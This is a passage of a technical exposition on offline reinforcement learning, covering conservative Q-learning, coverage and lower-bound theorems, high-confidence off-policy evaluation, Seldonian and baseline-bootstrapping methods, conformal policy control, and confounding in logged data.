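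Many choices of $D$ penalise any change in the action probabilities, so a policy learned from random behaviour has to stay fairly random. A better constraint would forbid only actions that don't appear in the data and let the agent concentrate on the best of the rest. The agent usually also has to estimate $\pi_\beta$, which is difficult when the data mix several ways of behaving. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a model that averages their actions steers into the obstacle.

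A second remedy lowers the estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat{\pi}_\beta}[Q(s,a)] \right] + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a,s' \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ \left( Q(s,a) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat{Q}(s,a) \right)^2 \right]$$

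The last term is ordinary value learning, where $\hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat{Q}$ is the reward plus the discounted next value. The log-sum term roughly equals the largest value in each state, so minimising it lowers the value of whichever action is rated highest. The subtracted term raises the values of actions in the data. Recorded actions therefore stay near the values that the data support, but no term raises the values of unseen actions.

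The effect is easiest to see in a simpler, tabular version, where the penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ prefers. Each estimate falls by $\alpha(\pi/\hat{\pi}_\beta - 1)$. Suppose the data support a value of 10 for each of two actions, the old controller chose them 10% and 90% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate for the rare action drops to 6 and the estimate for the common one rises to about 10.4. The common action's estimate is too high, but the policy's average, 8.2, is below the true value of 10.

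Kumar and colleagues prove that this average is a lower bound on the policy's true value if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. More data allow a smaller $\alpha$. The basic proof applies to values stored in a table and assumes that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action, which excludes the hardest case. According to the project page, *Conservative Q-Learning*, the learned values fell below actual returns in tests, whereas ensembles and a method that constrained the policy tended to overestimate them. On a small dataset, however, the penalty can push the estimated values of good but rarely recorded actions far too low.

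The third remedy learns a model of the dynamics and practises inside it. An unrestricted agent will seek out places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards, so designers subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ might be the disagreement within an ensemble. SOOPER uses the same idea with the sign reversed, adding uncertainty to the estimated cost.

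Small errors in a model build up quickly over a long run. Levine and colleagues quote a bound on the gap between a policy's predicted and real return. If rewards are at most 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the model's predicted probabilities are off by 1%, the bound allows a gap of 198 even for the policy that collected the data, although the largest possible return is 100. Many methods therefore simulate only short runs that start from recorded states.

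Offline learning also needs better uncertainty estimates than exploration does. An agent that explores can make progress if its range of plausible values includes the good options, even among many bad ones, because trials rule out the bad ones. An offline agent can't test its options, so it needs a way to tell which of its estimates are reliable.

### What pessimism guarantees

All three remedies are forms of *pessimism*, which means judging an action by a cautious estimate where data are scarce. Suppose the agent can compute a lower bound $L(\pi)$ on the true return $J(\pi)$ of every policy, and that the bound is never more than $w(\pi)$ below the truth. If it picks the policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the highest lower bound, then for any other policy $\pi$,

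$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge L(\hat{\pi}) \ge L(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - w(\pi)$$

How far the learned policy falls short of another policy depends only on how uncertain the agent is about that other policy. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, including ones better than the behaviour policy that produced the data. For example, it may combine the first half of one recorded run with the second half of another.

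The usual measure of *coverage* compares how often a policy would take an action in a state with how often that pair occurs in the data:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of policy $\pi$'s steps that fall on the state-action pair $(s,a)$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. If a plant used an efficient setting in 2% of records and a new policy would use it half the time, the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ is 25. This ratio can grow quickly with the length of a plan. If reaching a good state takes ten choices in a row, each of which the old controller made half the time, a policy that always makes them has a ratio of 1,024.

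*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and others that, in the tabular setting, the data needed to approach the best policy grows in proportion to the number of states and that policy's coverage ratio. If the ratio is infinite, because the best policy relies on something absent from the data, no algorithm is guaranteed to approach it. The agent can still do about as well as lesser policies that the data do cover.

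### Good coverage and a good model are not enough

With function approximation, one might hope that the amount of data an agent needs depends on the complexity of the model instead of the number of states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that two natural-seeming conditions are together insufficient to guarantee this, as Chen and Jiang had conjectured in 2019. The first, *concentrability*, means that the coverage ratio is bounded for every policy at every step. The second, *realizability*, means that the agent's class of candidate value functions includes the true one.

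In their proof, the agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to a reward of 3/8 per step, before discounting. The second leads to a random room from an unknown subset of a huge number of rooms. Each room in this subset leads either to a jackpot state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to a dud state, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the rooms outside this subset, which lead either to the dud or to a hidden state that is also unreachable.

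The data sample all the rooms evenly, reachable or not. There are two kinds of world:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the jackpot from a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the hidden state from an unreachable room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Records that end in the jackpot | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Records that end in the dud | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Records that end in the hidden state | 3/8 | 3/8 |

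The second door is worth 1/4 per step in World 1 and 1/2 in World 2, so the agent should take the first door in World 1 and the second in World 2. But the overall frequencies in the data are the same in both worlds. The reward in the hidden state would distinguish them, since it is 1/3 in World 1 and 1 in World 2, but the data contain no step taken from that state. Concentrability doesn't require the data to cover it, because no policy can reach it.

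These rewards also give every room in a world the same value, so the candidate class needs only two functions, one for each world, and the agent can't use either to tell which rooms are reachable. The agent could learn more if the same room appeared several times in the data, but that rarely happens when there are enough rooms. Foster and colleagues show that any algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states, even though the coverage ratio never exceeds 16. An agent allowed to act could tell the two worlds apart by going through the second door a few dozen times and counting the jackpots.

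The problem arises because the data include records from unreachable rooms, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. If the records came only from reachable rooms, the share ending in the jackpot would give the answer directly.

Real logs cannot contain unreachable states, so the second theorem uses data that policies could have produced. Its construction stacks several layers of rooms so that policies reach the revealing state only very rarely. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on the number of samples is the smallest of three quantities: roughly the cube root of the number of states, $2^{C/32}$ for a coverage bound $C$, and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. For $C = 64$ the bound is at most four samples, so the theorem is informative only when coverage is much weaker, meaning a larger $C$. At $C = 640$, the second quantity is about a million.

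### Which conditions restore learning

The best-known extra condition is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying one step of value learning to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The two-door class fails because combining one world's values with the other's dynamics gives different values to reachable and unreachable rooms. To be complete, the class would need a separate function for every possible subset of rooms. Enlarging a class can only help realizability, but adding a single function can destroy completeness, so a bigger network isn't necessarily safer.

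Efficient learning is also possible without completeness under other conditions. One is stronger coverage, in which the data include every state that could follow any state and action, reachable or not. Such data would have exposed the hidden state. Foster and colleagues also note that their two original conditions are enough when the dynamics are deterministic. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that recording whole runs instead of separate steps makes efficient learning possible again if the values of all policies are linear in known features and concentrability holds.

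| What the class represents | What the data cover | Further condition | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy | Every policy | None | No |
| Optimal values | Every policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Values of every policy | One good policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Optimal values | Every possible next state | None | Yes |
| Values of every policy, linearly | Every policy | Whole runs | Yes |
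| Optimal values | The best policy | Completeness | No |
| Optimal values | The best policy | Completeness and a clear best action | Yes |

The second and third rows come from results that *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes to earlier papers. A weaker coverage condition, requiring only that the data vary in every direction of the feature space, is far from enough for efficient learning. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives a lower bound of $(d/2)^H$ samples for $d$ features and $H$ steps, which is about 95 trillion samples for ten features and 20 steps.

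The last two rows are the most relevant to conservative Q-learning, which estimates optimal values from data that cover only some policies. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove the negative result with another choice between two opening actions. After one opening, the recorded action earns 1. After the other, the recorded action earns nothing, and there are two unrecorded actions, one that earns 1 and one that loses 2. Under perfect play the openings are almost equally good, so their estimated values barely differ. But a cautious agent will stick to recorded actions, so choosing the wrong opening lowers its reward by about 1. The agent can therefore know the optimal values almost exactly without knowing which policy it can safely follow. If the openings differ by 0.01 in immediate reward, telling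 them apart by their estimated values takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

Learning becomes feasible again if the best action is clearly better than the rest, or if the objective rewards staying near a reference policy. The same paper gives the first bound on how much data conservative Q-learning needs when values are not stored in a table. It also shows that two kinds of pessimism can disagree. Suppose action X is worth 1 and action Y is worth 0 in one possible world, while X is worth 0.49 and Y is worth 0.51 in another. Judging each action by its own worst case favours X, which loses at most 0.02 compared with the better action. Many value-based methods instead assume the world in which the best achievable value is lowest. That is the second world, so they choose Y, which loses 1 if the first world is the real one.

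### How offline methods perform in 2026

The largest comparison so far had no clear winner. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten methods on 114 datasets from simulated control tasks and Atari games. Action Chunking with Transformers, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, came first overall in continuous control. On Atari, copying only the higher-scoring recorded runs came first, and copying all the recorded runs came second. Conservative Q-learning came third on Atari but last in continuous control, although its 2020 paper had reported returns two to five times those of earlier methods. Its original code did no better than the 2026 implementation on the tasks both covered.

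Imitation probably does well partly because many of these datasets came from trained agents, whose behaviour is good enough to copy. The ranking of methods depended considerably on the source of the data. A value-based method that only considers actions similar to recorded ones did best on data from scripted controllers, which most closely resembles the logs of a plant run by fixed rules, though there were only eight such datasets. Benchmarks of 10 to 15 datasets, a common size, produced a different winner from the full set 20–25% of the time.

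The tuning is a bigger obstacle for real systems. For most combinations of method and dataset, the team tried about 200 settings and scored each resulting policy over 100 episodes, for a total of about 20,000 episodes per combination. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but even 25 would require 2,500 episodes with untested policies. A plant operator who wants to avoid unsafe trials cannot choose settings this way and has to estimate from the records which policy is best.

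### Going online brings the risk back

Because the data limit what an offline agent can learn, engineers often let it keep learning on the real system. The grasping robot, for example, improved considerably with further practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this is "not a loophole around safety", because once the policy collects new data, it must meet the same safety requirements as any other online controller.

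Switching from recorded data to live learning can make a good policy worse. Suppose pessimism has led an agent to value its usual setting at 60 when the true value is 100. It tries another setting, truly worth 70, and soon learns that value. The agent then moves to the worse setting because it looks better, and stays there until new experience corrects the first estimate. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures in this phase to rapidly growing errors on the old data and diverging value estimates.

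In controlled experiments, *ANCHOR* (2026) found that training without the old data after the switch to online learning can cause a catastrophic collapse, while keeping the offline penalty can lower final performance. As *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the caution that protects the agent offline also discourages the exploration it needs to improve. *ANCHOR* instead keeps the policy close to its pretrained version at first and gradually relaxes this constraint. This may prevent an early collapse, but as the constraint relaxes, the agent again tries actions that the records do not cover.

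In the two-button problem, if operators always pressed the right-hand button, their log shows that it is safe and contains nothing about the left one. A pessimistic agent keeps pressing the right-hand button, while an agent told to improve on the operators has to learn about the left one some other way.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds a fallback policy when it fine-tunes robots on physical tasks. The fallback takes over whenever the predicted risk of failure over the next several steps exceeds a threshold. The predictor must have learned what leads to failure, but the logs of careful operators contain few examples.

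## What does a statistical guarantee given before deployment promise?

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced, so an operator can judge the new policy before running it. An estimate alone may be wrong, so several methods attach a guarantee to the policy they recommend:

$$\Pr\left( J(\hat{\pi}) \ge J(\pi_\beta) - \zeta \right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

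Here $J$ is the expected return, $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that the algorithm outputs, and $\pi_\beta$ is the baseline, usually the policy already in use. The designer chooses the permitted loss $\zeta$, which may be zero, and the permitted chance of error $\delta$, often 5%.

The probability in the guarantee reflects randomness in the data. If 1,000 plants each ran such an algorithm on their own records, with $\delta$ at 5% and $\zeta$ at zero, at most about 50 should end up with a worse controller. That 5% limit is a share of all the plants, including those that keep their old controller, so the share of new controllers that are worse can be much higher. If no better policy existed, 950 plants might keep the old controller while the other 50 installed new ones that were all worse.

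### Reweighting recorded runs

*Importance sampling* is the basic tool for such guarantees because it needs no model of the plant. The probability of a run $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Dividing the probability of a run under the new policy by its probability under the old one cancels everything that belongs to the environment. What remains is the run's *weight*:

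$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is the average of weight times return, $w(\tau)R(\tau)$, over the recorded runs. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, because the old policy's probabilities cancel as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\left[ w(\tau) R(\tau) \right] = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)\, \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)}\, R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau) R(\tau) = J(\pi)$$

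Suppose an old controller picks each of two settings half the time. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing. A new policy would pick the first setting with probability 0.9. Records of the first setting get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and records of the second get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Half the records contribute 1.8 and half contribute nothing, so the average is 0.9, the new policy's true expected reward.

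The method requires the probability with which the old policy chose each recorded action. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out some of the new policy's runs. If returns are never negative, this omission makes the estimate too low on average, so a lower bound based on it still holds. Importance sampling also works under partial observability if both policies choose actions using only the recorded observations.

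### The price of a long run

Weights multiply from step to step, so they soon become extreme. In the two-setting example, the mean squared weight for one step is

$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

If the same choice recurs independently at 20 steps, the mean squared weight is $1.64^{20}$, or about 19,800. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded runs by this figure gives the number of runs of the new policy that would be equally informative. So 100,000 recorded runs are about as informative as five runs of the new policy. At one step every five minutes, a cooling plant would need 19 years to record those 100,000 runs.

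The reason is that the most relevant runs are almost never in the log. The new policy would pick the first setting at all 20 steps in about 12% of its runs, but the old controller would do so in only about one run in a million. A log of 100,000 runs therefore has only a 9% chance of containing even one such run, which would have a weight of about 127,000. A typical logged run, with ten choices of each setting, has a weight of about 0.00004.

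Evaluating a smaller change of policy takes much less data. If the new policy picked the first setting with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the mean squared weight over 20 steps would be 2.2, and 100,000 runs would give about as much information as 46,000 runs of the new policy itself. Weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that step can also reduce the data needed, since later choices cannot affect that reward. This *per-decision* version helps with early rewards but not with a reward that comes at the end.

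The weights also distort every property of the returns except their mean. If every run earned 1 under both policies, the true variance of the return would be zero, but the weighted returns would have a variance of about 19,800. A guarantee on the average may not be enough where stakes are high, so Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) derive a separate estimator for the variance in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*. That estimator is subject to the same exponential growth with the length of the run.

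### From an estimate to a lower bound

A guarantee needs a number that the true return will very probably exceed. Standard formulas for such bounds work badly with importance weights, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed with a simplified version of Mountain Car. In this classic test problem, an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. They recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps and scaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1. The importance sampling estimate for a new policy was 0.191, and four formulas gave these 95% lower bounds:

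| Formula | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| New inequality with capped values | 0.154 |

The first two formulas depend on the largest possible weighted return, which was about 2.5 billion, although the largest in the data was 316. Anderson's inequality uses the largest observed value instead, but it requires all the runs to come from a single behaviour policy.

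The new inequality caps every weighted return at a threshold, here about 100. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap must be low enough to limit extreme values without removing too much of the average, so the method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose it and the rest to compute the bound.

Even this bound needs a lot of data. In a second test, the team evaluated a policy for choosing web advertisements, using a simulator built from a large company's real traffic. Each run covered 20 advertisements. Users clicked on about 0.38% of them under the old policy and 0.43% under the new one. The team needed two million recorded runs to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many runs within days, but a cooling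 plant would need 380 years to record two million runs of 20 steps.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it once

A bound for one given policy does not yet make a safe learning algorithm, because the algorithm also has to choose the policy. The more policies it tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by keeping the search and the test apart:

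1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use only the training set to find a single candidate, the policy with the best predicted return among those predicted to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the chosen baseline. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

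Because the test set was not used to choose the candidate, a candidate worse than the baseline passes the test with probability at most $\delta$. The search can use any method, including a large neural network, without weakening this guarantee. A poor search only makes the candidate more likely to fail the test, in which case the operator keeps the old controller.

The team tried this on Mountain Car with $\delta$ at 5%, repeating each experiment 100 times. With 50 recorded runs, the method never changed the policy. With 900 it could produce an improvement, and with 5,000 it found an optimal policy. Keeping the candidate close to the old policy reduced the number of runs needed for an improvement from 900 to 400, because a search with little data otherwise tends to pick policies that look excellent in training and then fail the test.

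An operator can repeat the procedure as new data arrive, but the risk of error grows with each round. The original paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With a $\delta$ of 5%, ten rounds could carry a risk of up to 50%. Keeping the total risk over ten rounds to 5% would require a $\delta$ of 0.5% in each round.

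Rejecting a whole policy is wasteful if it is doubtful only in some situations. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the candidate abstain on individual cases, uses the baseline's choice for those cases, and then tests the combined policy. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5%. Those tests involved single choices between two actions, not the long sequences of decisions that make weights grow extremely large.

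### Tighter bounds that are only approximate

The capped inequality makes no false assumptions, but it is far more cautious than $\delta$ requires. In a simulation with data skewed like weighted returns, it made no errors in 100,000 trials, although 5,000 were allowed. A *bootstrap* bound comes much closer to the permitted error rate. The method draws a new set of runs at random from the log, with repetition, and recomputes the estimate. It does this 2,000 times, and the bound is roughly the value that only 5% of the estimates fall below. The version that Thomas and colleagues used also corrects for skewed data. On Mountain Car, it gave improvements with as few as 50 runs.

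The bootstrap assumes that the log is representative, which a small log may not be. A rare run missing from the log is also missing from all 2,000 redrawn sets. Thomas and colleagues call such methods "semi-safe". In their repeated-improvement tests on Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of the accepted policies were wrongly declared safe, whichever bound was used, but no theorem ensures this for other problems.

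How designers scale the rewards also matters. In Mountain Car every step gives a reward of -1, so the best conceivable return is zero. Most weights are close to zero, and multiplying a bad return by such a weight makes it look almost perfect. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) found that the bootstrap gave overconfident bounds when they left returns unscaled. Scaling returns to between 0 and 1 makes the small weights produce underestimates instead, which is the safer error for a lower bound.

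Hanna and colleagues combined the bootstrap with learned models to get tight bounds from still less data. Their first method fits a model of the dynamics to each redrawn set of runs and simulates the new policy in it, which avoids importance weights. Their second, a *doubly robust* method, keeps the weights but uses a model to cancel part of the noise they cause. A wrong model cancels less of the noise, but the estimate still approaches the true value as data accumulate.

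They tested both methods on Mountain Car, with 400 repetitions for each amount of data, and on CliffWorld, with 100. CliffWorld is a simulated task in which an agent steers around cliffs. Both methods generally came closer to the true value with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling did. Their error rates stayed around or below 5% except with extremely few runs, such as two.

The exception was a model that could not represent CliffWorld's true dynamics. The bound from pure simulation then settled at a value that was too low, and more data did not correct it. In another problem, the same kind of error could make the bound too high, and bad policies would pass with higher statistical confidence as data accumulated. Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on this error, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

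They advise using exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there are enough data. Sometimes only the model-based method is available, for instance when nobody knows the probabilities behind past decisions, as with doctors' choices of treatment. Every method has trouble with the log of a controller that always makes the same choice in the same state, as many rule-based plant controllers do.

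### Guarantees against a harm the user defines

A higher expected return is not always what matters most. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, therefore proposed *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, $g$, which is positive when a solution is unacceptable. The designer must then build an algorithm $a$ that, given data $D$, satisfies

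$$\Pr\left( g(a(D)) \le 0 \right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for whatever $g$ the user picks from a broad class. In their reinforcement learning version, $g$ is the increase in expected harm compared with the old policy. Users only have to recognise harm in a recorded run, for example by scoring it 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. They don't need to know how often a new policy would cause it, or how many units of reward it is worth.

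The main experiment used a detailed metabolic simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the unwanted behaviour was hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. Zero errors in 200 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

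The team also applied the framework to predicting university grades from entrance exams, using records of 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the two average errors within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% confidence. The confidence level is approximate because some of these algorithms rely on Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. The framework also doesn't protect against harms that the user did not think of.

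### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Importance sampling evaluates a policy on whole runs, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with their length. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this by deciding separately for each action in each state whether there are enough data to change the old policy. Their method, SPIBB (unrelated to the statistical bootstrap), counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. Where the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the old one's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in each state to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value under a model fitted to the data.

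Suppose the log contains 80 visits to some state, and the old controller chose setting A 48 times, B 24 times and C 8 times, in line with its probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With a threshold of 10, C has too few samples, so the new policy keeps it at 10%, however good or bad it looks, and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B looks better in the log. A variant allows the new policy to reduce the probability of C but not raise it. Laroche and colleagues found this variant even safer in their experiments, although their safety proof does not cover it.

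The guarantee has the form given at the start of this section. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and returns between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, the permitted loss is

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \ln \frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}$$

For a given $V_{\max}$, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, instead of exponentially, but it can still be too large to be useful. One of the paper's test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. If returns lie between −1 and 1 and $\delta$ is 5%, the first term is about 180 for a threshold of 10 records per state-action pair. No policy could lose more than 2, so the bound adds no protection. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million.

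Researchers therefore choose the threshold by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 because it seemed the best compromise. In practice, the evidence for SPIBB's reliability comes from tests rather than the theorem. Laroche and colleagues generated random data sets 100,000 times for various environments, trained every method on each, and compared both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of results. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB outperformed the existing methods on both measures. One of those methods, high-confidence policy improvement, performed best with $\delta$ set to 0.9, which allows a 90% chance of error and so removes nearly all of its guarantee.

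Knowing more about the plant's structure can reduce the data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools records from situations governed by the same unknown probability. If a robot is equally likely to slip on every square of an icy grid, a step on any square is evidence about all of them. Pooling records and removing actions that no optimal policy would take together cut the data requirement by several orders of magnitude in the paper's tests.

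Counting also requires exact states to recur, which they don't in a working plant. Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version that estimates how often similar states have occurred, but their theorems apply to finite sets of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to learned representations by keeping each new policy close to the current one. Its algorithm learns online, so it has to run every intermediate policy.

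### Limiting a new policy by reference to a safe one

The methods so far either accept a finished policy or reject it, or else build a cautious one from the start. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, take any policy that someone has already optimised and restrain it until its risk is acceptable. They need a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose true risk is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, and data from running it. The restrained version of the new policy $\pi$ is

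$$\pi^{(b)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\left( \pi(a \mid x),\; b\, \pi_0(a \mid x) \right)$$

where $x$ is the situation and $b$ caps how much more likely an action may be than under the safe policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for the safe policy and 0.9 and 0.1 for the new one, a cap of 0.2 gives back the safe policy. A cap of 1 gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, and a cap of 1.8 leaves the new policy unchanged. The agent can apply the cap by drawing actions from the new policy and rejecting some of them at random, without any retraining.

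The algorithm chooses the cap by trying values in increasing order. For each cap, it reweights the recorded losses to estimate the restrained policy's risk, and assumes that the next, unseen action will cause the largest possible loss. Suppose 15 of 99 equally weighted records were harmful, each with the maximum loss of 1. The cautious estimate is 16 out of 100, which is acceptable if $\alpha$ is 20%. The search stops at the first cap that fails, because testing the whole range and picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

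Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\, \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and an average change of 1%, the limit is 0.208. The proof assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

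An average-case guarantee limits the risk of harm averaged over both data sets and actions, whereas a high-probability guarantee limits the share of data sets that lead to a bad policy. Neither implies the other. Suppose the limit on risk is 5%. One method produces a harmless policy from 90% of data sets and a policy that does harm half the time from the other 10%. Its average risk is 5%, so it meets the average-case guarantee, but one operator in ten gets a policy with ten times the permitted risk. Another method produces a policy with a 5% risk from 95% of data sets and a policy that always does harm from the other 5%. It meets a 95% high-probability guarantee, although its average risk is 9.75%.

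A guarantee that holds on average is reasonable for someone who deploys many systems and can tolerate occasional failures. An operator with a single plant has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee, which requires a more cautious policy or more data.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic imitation of protein design, where some sequences are infeasible. Without a cap, soon more than 80% of its proposals were infeasible. The cap kept the rate under control, and with $\alpha$ somewhat above 0.6 the search found slightly better sequences than it did without the cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials. An infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation, so a failure rate of 60% can be acceptable in this setting.

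The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of situations the agent faces stays the same. In a cooling plant, each setting affects the next readings, so a new policy changes the situations it faces. Treating a whole run as a single action would account for this, but the capped ratio would then again be a product over every step. For a long run, an acceptable cap might leave the new policy almost the same as the old one.

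## Which problems do offline guarantees leave unsolved?

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on four assumptions. The log must include everything that influenced both the old policy's actions and their results. The environment must stay as it was when the log was recorded. The old policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new one would take. The operator must care more about the average return than about rare disasters. If any of these assumptions fails, a bad policy can pass the test at the stated confidence.

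### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records do not include severity. Doctors can see it, and it affects whom they treat with a certain drug:

| Patients | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 95% | 90% |

The drug helps both mild and severe patients, and giving it to everyone would result in 72.5% survival, compared with 65% if nobody got it. But of the 1,000 patients in the records, 500 got the drug, and 400 of those were severe, so only 295 of the 500 (59%) survived. Most of the 500 untreated patients were mild, and 400 of the 500 (80%) survived, so the records alone make the drug seem harmful.

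Severity is a *confounder* here, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. Survival under the doctors' policy is 69.5%. Importance sampling estimates 80% survival for a policy of never giving the drug, so that policy passes the test, but survival drops to 65% when it is used. More data would not correct the estimate. It would only shrink the margin of error around 80%, from about one percentage point with 10,000 patients to about a tenth of a point with a million.

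In *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can test for the absence of confounders using the data alone. A hospital where all patients were alike and the drug really cut survival from 80% to 59% would produce the same records.

If a program made the decisions and the log contains every input it used, no hidden factor can have influenced its choices. A cooling plant's old software might meet this condition, as long as no operator overrode it. Doctors' decisions don't meet it, because doctors also act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them.

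### Two clues to a hidden state

A hidden factor often affects something in the records. Suppose the records include two blood tests from before treatment. The first is high in 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, and the second is high in 80% and 20%. The tests err independently, and they are linked to treatment and survival only through severity.

Comparing only patients with the same result on the first test is not enough. Averaged over both results, survival still appears to be 66% with the drug and 72% without it, because the test misclassifies some patients. The second test makes it possible to correct for this. Among patients who got the drug, the records show:

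| First test | Share with a high second test | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| High | 78.4% | 51.2% |
| Low | 38.5% | 81.2% |

The analyst looks for two scores, one for a high second test and one for a low one, whose average matches survival in both rows:

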